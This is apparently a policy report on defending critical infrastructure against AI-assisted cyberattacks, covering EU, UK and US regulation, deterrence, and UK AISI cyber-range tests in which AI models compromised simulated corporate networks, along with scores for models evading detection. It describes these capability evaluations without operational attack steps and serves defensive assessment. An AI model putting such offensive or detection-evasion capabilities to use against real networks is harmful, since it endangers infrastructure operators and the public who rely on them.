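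The argument depends partly on how much better the best models are than others at finding flaws. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at this, and the UK Government pilot found that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well when people use them carefully. If so, restricting the strongest model gives defenders less time than Anthropic hopes, but defenders without access to it also lose less.

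Both sides are probably right, but about different software. A browser with paid engineers and automatic updates should become much harder to attack. Roth's warning about cheap AI agents applies to software whose flaws nobody is repairing, such as a forgotten supplier portal or an unsupported freezer controller. National infrastructure will contain a lot of both kinds of software for the next few years.

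Exploitation figures offer only limited evidence so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had used just two of 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. The low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that they were repaired in time, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. More useful measures would include how often two searchers independently find the same flaw, how many serious flaws each new release contains, and what share of attacks use a flaw before its patch exists.

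The most direct comparison is between how long attackers take to exploit a flaw and how long organisations take to patch it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. In 2024 Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to use. The two studies cover different flaws and predate current AI models, but they suggest that most affected systems are still unpatched when attacks begin.

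Average patching times can hide unpatched servers. If a company patches 900 of its 1,000 servers within two days and forgets the rest, its median time to patch looks excellent, but an AI agent that scans all 1,000 will find the other 100. Assessors should ask when the last server received the patch.

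## Getting safeguards adopted across a country

Most attacks that have reached hospitals, ministries and power plants exploited weaknesses with well-known fixes. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, expects the same fixes to prevent the attacks of the next 18 months, including those that use AI, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. Governments can use laws and money to push organisations to adopt them, and can try to make attacks riskier for the attackers. How well these measures work depends on why organisations don't already use cheap safeguards.

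### Who pays and who loses

The organisation that pays for a safeguard often isn't the one that loses most from an attack. A water company might face a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost it £1 million and its customers £20 million. A safeguard costing £100,000 a year would halve that chance, saving the company £10,000 a year on average and its customers £200,000. The company has no financial reason to buy it, even though the combined saving of £210,000 is more than twice what the safeguard costs.

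The costs of the 2025 attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover spread in a similar way. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, put the total loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers with no say in the carmaker's security. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company and its suppliers (Miller, *Cyber security*). The guarantee may have saved jobs, but it also gives large firms some reason to expect help after the next attack.

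Old systems are expensive to replace, and a shop's customers won't notice if it swaps a working freezer controller for a safer one. Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC said the country had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap", ITPro reported. AI agents that can quickly find neglected systems make it riskier to keep them, but owners still have to pay for replacements before they see any benefit.

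Buyers also struggle to tell a secure product from an insecure one. If two pump controllers have the same features, the cheaper one usually sells, so a maker that spends more on secure design loses business. Buyers can't easily see how well a supplier has prepared for an attack either. In a Make UK survey cited in Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, 30 percent of British manufacturers reported a recent incident affecting them or their supply chain, and only half of those had a response plan.

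### European rules for operators and products

The EU's main law for operators, the NIS2 directive, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and public administration. They must take measures such as backups, access control and checks on suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Boards must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

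NIS2 is a directive, so it works through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 countries that they had not fully done so. NIS2's food rules apply to wholesalers and factories rather than ordinary shops, so many of the French supermarkets that lost their freezers in October 2026 are probably not covered.

Most of the evidence of NIS2's effect is about spending. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in 2024 that the organisations it surveyed spent 9 percent of their IT budgets on security, up about two percentage points in two years. The increase suggests boards were paying attention, but it doesn't show that fewer attacks succeeded.

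The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, wherever the maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with the first warning due within 24 hours, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). From 11 December 2027, new products must be secure by design and receive security updates. Importers and distributors must not sell a product if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules, according to Legal 500's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover.

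A controller with a published factory password would be hard to defend under these rules. But makers can assess most products themselves, and only those on the "important" and "critical" lists face stricter checks, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*. Neither list includes industrial controllers as a category, so a freezer controller's CE mark may rest on its maker's own assessment. The act also exempts products sold before December 2027 from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them, so the old Danfoss controllers in French shops can stay as they are.

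### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain still relies on regulations from 2018. A government review in 2022 found that only just over half of the operators covered had updated or strengthened their security policies since the regulations took effect. This suggests that regulation may change behaviour, but only slowly.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to larger firms that manage other companies' IT, to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, and to companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of electrical load in consumer appliances. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes a reporting scheme with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. As introduced, the bill allows fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide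 turnover for serious breaches.

The bill has moved slowly. Its main provisions were ready three years before the government introduced it, according to The Record's *UK delays introducing new cybersecurity legislation, again*. The House of Commons passed it in June 2026, and MPs debated it again in late November after the House of Lords added a clause on AI agents. Much of the detail will come in later regulations, and Pinsent Masons reported that the proposed implementation period runs into 2029. An assessor should therefore treat the bill's new duties as specified at best, and not yet in place.

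The new AI clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, who works for a company that monitors such agents, objects that an organisation can't lose oversight it never had. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group, had asked Parliament for more practical measures: a way for operators to disable a compromised AI system and a fallback to run the service without it, because an operator with no fallback has a reason to leave the system running.

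A comment in RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026) points out that the bill, unlike NIS2, excludes most of the public sector. Departments have a separate action plan, but a specialist quoted in The Record found no meaningful enforcement in it. The bill also excludes the food sector. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister wrote to MPs to explain why in July, three months before the attack on French freezers.

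On 3 December the government also announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure operators. Medium-sized and large organisations would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours but would not need permission to pay a ransom (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The ban requires legislation, which has no timetable yet, and the government did not explain in the announcement how it would enforce the ban (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*).

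Banning critical infrastructure providers from paying ransoms is meant to deter gangs from attacking them. But the government won't publish a full list of these providers, so a gang often won't know whether a victim is allowed to pay. Many gangs also attack whoever is vulnerable. The ban may still help by forcing hospitals to take restoring their systems seriously. It would not deter a state that wants to destroy data.

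### The American patchwork

The United States regulates infrastructure sector by sector. Companies that run the main electricity grid must follow cybersecurity standards written by an industry body, NERC, and approved by a federal regulator. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused an American blackout, but attackers' restraint may explain this as much as the standards do.

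Water companies have much weaker rules. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged the requirement in court, arguing among other things that the agency had exceeded its powers. The court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. The following month, hackers linked to Iran began taking over controllers at American waterworks. The inspections would have come too late to stop them, but might have found many of the default passwords left on the controllers.

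A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026, so an assessor should check the rule's current status before relying on it.

A separate 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks with the government and each other. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then renewed it for short periods, including one that ran to the end of September 2026. These renewals matter because if a company's lawyers doubt the protection, it may wait days to share a warning that other companies need within hours.

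CISA can't close these gaps itself, because its orders, such as BOD 26-04, don't bind private companies.

### Security duties for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers, and the EU has a code of practice that helps them comply with its AI Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the two newer state laws.

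| Law or code | Main security-related duty | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers protecting unreleased weights | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
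| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Outside auditors check compliance from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU code of practice | State which attackers the security should stop, and take measures to match | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Signing is voluntary; the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |

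None of the four sets a required security level or obliges a developer to keep out a foreign intelligence service. California's law refers to "internal or external parties" but doesn't specify how capable they might be. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 mentioned "sophisticated actors", but the state then rewrote the law largely on California's model.

The EU code comes closest. Developers that sign it must plan for outside attackers who don't work for a state, for insiders, and for "other expected threat actors". A developer that expects China to try to steal its weights would therefore seem to have to plan for China. But each developer decides which attackers it expects, and the code doesn't require a standard like SL5. Anthropic has signed, but its published controls don't cover states or sophisticated insiders, so the Commission may eventually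 have to decide whether those controls are enough.

California and the EU differ on when the theft of model weights must be reported. In California, it counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy who only copied a model would not trigger a report. The EU code calls for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, to be reported within about five days, even if nobody is hurt.

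California's law lets the state enforce a company's published promises, which also gives developers a reason to promise little. Illinois's audits may prove more useful, because an auditor could check whether controls are actually in place, which outsiders currently can't do. There is no good public evidence yet that any of these laws has made a model harder to steal.

### Agencies with fewer people and more work

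Laws and warnings need staff to put them into practice. CISA had about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 and roughly 2,400 by the end of it, after the Trump administration's cuts and buyouts. An internal memo from November 2025 reported vacancies of about 40 percent in key areas and described plans to hire in 2026. New recruits don't immediately replace the people who left, since a small waterworks may have relied on one regional adviser who knew its equipment.

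In September 2025, CISA also stopped funding a centre that shares threat information among state and local governments, and the centre now charges membership fees. The smallest towns, which need the help most, are the most likely to drop out. The FBI plans to put a specialist in industrial control systems in each of its 56 field offices. That should help after an attack, but it doesn't replace an agency whose main job is prevention.

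Britain is spending more on cyber defence. It has set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence, and £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. Cyberattacks cost British organisations almost £15 billion a year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026). The two sums together are less than 1 percent of that, so the spending would pay for itself if it prevented 1 percent of one year's losses.

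So far, though, these are only budgets. A centre that finds 10,000 exposed systems will help only if their owners fix them, and in Project Glasswing repairs have already fallen far behind discoveries. Demand is rising too. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

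### Going after the attackers

Governments can also act against the people behind attacks. An indictment accuses named people of crimes and makes foreign travel risky for them. Sanctions freeze their assets and make it illegal to pay them. Disruption means seizing servers, domain names or stolen money, or removing malware from hijacked machines.

In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI still puts arrests and prosecutions first where they are possible, but concedes that many attackers live where American police can't reach them. It therefore also counts seizing attackers' servers and money and dismantling their tools as successes. The FBI wants to target several of these at once, with whichever agency or company has the best access leading each stage, and to warn victims within minutes of spotting a threat rather than days. CyberScoop found that the strategy largely reflects what the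 FBI was already doing.

Disrupting attackers' infrastructure often works for a while. In May 2025 Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized much of the infrastructure behind Lumma Stealer, the password-stealing program whose data Russian spies later used. Researchers saw it recovering within weeks. The FBI removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of American routers, but SecurityScorecard reported later in 2024 that the group was rebuilding its network. A delay of a few weeks can be worth the effort if defenders use it to replace the routers.

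The results against ransomware are better. In February 2024, police from ten countries took over servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, and it never fully recovered. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about a third that year. Victims probably also contributed to the fall by keeping better backups and refusing to pay more often.

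Sanctions are harder to judge. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but it opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year, as Martin reports. Probably few of the companies that might pay a ransom worry about a rule that nobody has yet enforced. Sanctions also did not stop Shahid Kaveh.

The strongest example of deterring a state involves China. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and in September 2015, under threat of sanctions, China agreed not to steal such secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen since mid-2014, though it attributed the fall partly to reforms in the Chinese military. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. US pressure may therefore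 have reduced commercial spying for a few years, at a time when China wanted good relations with Washington.

International rules have had less visible effect. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which UN members later endorsed. One is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The attack on Polish heat and power plants looks like a clear breach, but nobody can enforce the norm. Pre-positioning is harder to condemn under this norm, because an intruder who only keeps access has not yet damaged anything. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on controlling advanced AI, including keeping powerful systems away from those who would misuse them.

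These measures seem to deter some criminals, who can make money more easily elsewhere. They probably do little to deter a state that regards access to a rival's power grid as preparation for war. Fear of military retaliation may still make a state hesitate to cause a deadly blackout in peacetime, but grid operators can't count on that fear lasting through a crisis.

### The argument over mandates

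Opponents of more regulation worry first about cost. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a British minister defended the bill's limited scope by arguing that blanket coverage of new sectors would burden the economy and stifle growth. The burden is heavier for a village waterworks, which can't hire a compliance team as a national grid company can. Rules also overlap. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs who must follow British and European rules at once. The people trying to stop an attack may also have to write several reports about it.

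Rules can also reward paperwork. An inspector can check in ten minutes that a company has a recovery plan but needs much longer to see whether it works, so companies tend to focus on having a plan rather than on being able to recover. Laws are slow to take effect. Britain's reform will have taken about seven years from its main proposals to full effect, while ARTEX went from release to use by state hackers in a few months. A law that listed specific products or techniques would be out of date before it applied.

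One argument for mandates is that voluntary measures have achieved little. ANSSI's long-standing advice did not keep French freezer controllers off the internet. Only about 60 firms, a tiny fraction of Britain's larger companies, have signed the country's voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. A common rule also keeps operators that buy safeguards from being put at a disadvantage, because their competitors have to pay for the same ones. In the water company example, only a legal duty or a subsidy would make the £100,000 safeguard worth buying.

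Narrow rules that specify results avoid many of the objections. Since April 2024, Britain has banned manufacturers from selling consumer devices with the same default password on every unit. The rule is short, cheap to follow and easy to check by inspecting a device. A government could extend it to industrial controllers, or pay for the changes at the smallest waterworks.

Regulators could apply a similar rule to equipment already in use. Many of the exposed Danfoss controllers in France had been online for months before the October attack. If ANSSI had had the legal power, it could have required internet providers to identify the owners, given the owners 30 days to disconnect the controllers from the internet, and fined those who ignored the warning. Owners would have needed a VPN so their contractors could still reach the controllers, but they could have set one up without a compliance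 department.

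## Testing whether the defences hold

Checking a machine for a default password takes seconds, but finding out whether a whole network would withstand an intruder takes much longer. Most organisations have only partial evidence, because each of the usual tests covers a different part of the defence.

### From reading documents to staging an attack

A compliance auditor checks an organisation against a list of requirements by reading its policies, interviewing staff and examining some of its machines. This is a good way to find missing safeguards. In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps, even in basics such as monitoring and response planning. Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass shows only that the safeguards are in place, not that they would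 stop an attack.

An audit also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. In Help Net Security's *Why Active Directory weaknesses stay open for years* (2026), David Fuhr of the security company intcube describes a statewide audit that left many municipalities with reports of up to 150 pages. Fuhr says nobody really reads that much, and many of these municipalities have only one or two administrators. Twenty-seven municipalities then worked together for 12 weeks to secure their Windows servers and accounts, testing risky changes in a lab first. They took measurements at the start and end, which can show whether the weaknesses are gone.

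Penetration testers go further by trying to break in, usually for a few days or weeks and within agreed limits. A successful attempt proves that a route exists, but if they fail, another tester might still find one. AI found a five-step chain of weaknesses in the systems of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 of model time, so an organisation with the staff to check the results could afford to repeat such a test after every major change.

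A red team imitates a real attacker for weeks or months, often without warning the defenders, and so tests people as well as machines. In November 2024, CISA described one such exercise at an American critical infrastructure organisation. The team got in through a remote-control program left over from an earlier security test by outsiders, then took over the organisation's Windows domain. In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard reported on a search for real intruders at another infrastructure organisation. They found no sign of any, but many workstations shared an administrator password, and ordinary accounts could reach the industrial control network from office computers, so the network's segmentation wouldn't have stopped an attack.

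Recovery exercises assume the attacker has succeeded, and measure how long the organisation takes to restore its services or how long it can manage without them. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, the Australian Signals Directorate now wants critical infrastructure operators to be able to run essential services for three months while disconnected from the internet and all other outside systems. A test that long can expose dependencies that a shorter one would miss. A waterworks can manage without its billing system for a week or two, but after three months it may not have enough money to pay its staff. Operators don't appear to have published any results against this target yet.

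Real attacks also show how quickly defenders respond. FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026) recounts an intrusion at an American nuclear research laboratory, later attributed to APT41, a group linked to China. Staff noticed the intruders within 24 hours and took all internet-facing applications offline after about 36 hours. The laboratory's monitoring tools had detected the problem but could not react to it, because staff had disabled that function after users complained that the tools slowed things down. An audit that checked only whether the tools were installed would not have found that this function was disabled.

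A cyber range is a simulated network that testers can attack, damage and reset without harming anyone. In NATO's Locked Shields exercise in 2025, multinational teams defended simulated power, communications and military systems against human attackers. A joint German and Singaporean team came first, but that result doesn't establish whether either country's real power grid would have withstood the attacks.

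### The Last Ones

AISI uses cyber ranges to measure what AI attackers can do. It used to rely on hacking puzzles, but Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A model can be good at every step of an intrusion and still fail when it has to choose the next one.

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. To take over the network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps through a chain of planted weaknesses, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A later version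 succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Both ranges were easy targets. As of July, the UK AI Security Institute noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after the April test, the institute advised companies to get the security basics right. This was reasonable advice, since the simulated company had neglected them. Nobody yet knew how a model would do against a company that had the basics in place.

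### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the range's security architecture. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

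The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company divides its Windows accounts among three "forests" (separately administered groups of machines and users), one each for the corporate, management and research networks. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software on the machines looks for hostile behaviour.

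Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, with no login for the company's systems and no internet access. Its task was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. Windows accepts such a hash in place of the password for some logins, so anyone who has it can control the machines in that network. The designers did not deliberately create a route to the hash, and they gave the models no hints.

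The two ranges differ in several ways at once, so the step from one to the other is large.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Many recommended protections |
| Route to the goal | Planted, 32 steps | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on the machines |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | No result published |
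| GPT-5.6 Sol | Best result in AISI's summer comparison | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | No result given here | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No result given here | 12 of 12 runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative comparison. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it beat even Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones. It never solved Zero Energy, however, so skill at following a planted route evidently wasn't enough. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

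GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). All three costs are below the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur operation.

### The conditions of the test

The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply repeat the attack. The network's security software could react automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, suspended accounts or disconnected machines.

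AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on the simulated machines. One was Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, so its absence matters a good deal when the goal is to obtain such a secret. The software also lacked any security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

The most awkward problem was a mistake in a router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers. They still had no passwords, but they had skipped an important part of the intrusion. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". Red teams often start this way deliberately, because an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment. Here it was an accident,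 so the test doesn't show whether the models would have got in from outside.

Other conditions made the attack harder than it would be in many real companies. The simulated company had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems. Nobody guided the models, and Help Net Security notes that better supporting software or a larger budget might have improved their results. The company also kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. Zero Energy doesn't show whether that difference would help or hinder an attacker.

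### What 12 successes in a row can establish

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12), and a lower rate would make that chance smaller. So if the runs were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above about 78 percent.

For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower limit on the success rate is about 76 percent. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short, and counting that run as a failure would reduce the limit to about 66 percent. Even at that rate, the network would fall in about two of every three attempts, so it is still not secure.

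These limits apply only to Zero Energy as AISI set it up, including the router mistake. The twelve runs are a sample of only one network, and AISI didn't pick it at random, so we can't use the result to estimate what percentage of other networks the model can beat. Even if AISI had picked it at random from all the world's hardened networks, one success would only put the share that the model can beat above 5 percent.

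By the same arithmetic, if a network withstands ten out of ten independent attacks, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Getting that upper limit below 5 percent takes 59 failed attacks in a row. A company that commissions one penetration test a year and gets a clean report therefore has very little statistical evidence of safety, although the testers' notes on what they tried may still be useful.

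### Are the existing tools enough?

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). He says the tools, standards and frameworks that can protect Britain from AI attacks already exist, and that organisations now have to apply them, and check that they work, much more urgently. The recommendations Infosecurity Magazine lists are largely those the NCSC had already made against tools like ARTEX, though Haigh wants flaws fixed within hours, not days.

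Zero Energy already followed much of this advice and was still compromised. In April, AISI had reason to recommend basic security measures because its test network lacked them. The official advice in December was almost the same, although the network that had just been compromised was probably more secure than many real ones. If an attacker could get past good configuration, separate administration and encrypted traffic in 15 hours for $168, telling everyone to adopt these measures may not be enough.

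Haigh can reply that the test left out half of the advice. A company that followed all of it would have had current updates, Credential Guard and people watching for intruders. The models also had no reason to avoid detection. In separate tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra completed 52 percent of challenges in evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was much better than Sol at attacking. That is the best available reason to think that live defenders would make a difference, but the challenges were isolated exercises, and a model needs to evade detection only until it has finished.

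Defenders may not react quickly enough. At Idaho National Laboratory's pace, staff would have noticed GPT-6.2 Astra's median run nearly nine hours after it ended. They would have noticed GPT-6 Astra's median run before it ended, but would have disconnected the exposed systems with less than seven hours to spare. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and a model trying to avoid detection might work more slowly. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has also warned that automated defence might struggle to keep up with AI attacks, ITPro reported.

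Haigh can say that the router mistake left the network badly configured, so it wasn't a fair test of good practice. But AISI, a specialist security company and a national agency had all worked on this network for five months and still missed the mistake. A municipality with two administrators will make more mistakes like it. Existing tools may well be good enough when experts apply them perfectly, but that wouldn't help most of the organisations that have to use them.

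Zero Energy is good evidence against relying on a hardened network that nobody monitors, but it doesn't test Haigh's larger claim. Haigh acknowledges the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh also thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. The dispute hardly matters yet for those networks, because they haven't applied the tools that already exist.

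### A test that could settle it

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. These changes would fix the router problem and measure a model's ability to break in separately from its ability to move around inside the network. Settling the dispute would also require tests with full defences and live responders.

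Such a test would start with a network protected only by products any company can buy, with all recommended features on and all updates installed. The same model would attack it with and without a response team on duty. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much the responders add to the defence.

The responders should work normal shifts and not know when an attack will start. Some shifts should contain no attack, only harmless oddities such as an administrator working late, since a team that knows every alarm is real will react faster than it would at work. The simulated company also needs to keep serving customers during the test, and the responders should lose points for downtime, because otherwise they could win every time by disconnecting every system.

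AISI would have to decide in advance what counts as a win. A sensible rule is that the defenders win if they contain the model before it reaches its goal, without stopping the company's essential work for more than, say, an hour. If ordinary teams nearly always managed this, Haigh would be right. If even excellent teams regularly lost, defenders would need new tools. If excellent teams won but ordinary ones lost, existing tools would be sufficient in principle, but governments would have to find a way to provide skilled responders to organisations that can't hire their own.

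At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost, 59 runs would take about 38 days around the clock and cost roughly $10,000 in computing. Paying the responders would cost far more, and AISI would have to rotate teams so that they didn't learn the model's habits. Spreading the runs over different networks would also be better than repeating them all on one. If 20 networks chosen at random from a larger group all withstood the model's attacks, AISI could be 95 percent confident that the model could beat less than about 14 percent of that group.

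Even if the defenders clearly won, the result would not hold for long. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking capability was doubling every eight months, shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw two models exceed the faster trend. Haigh already advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.
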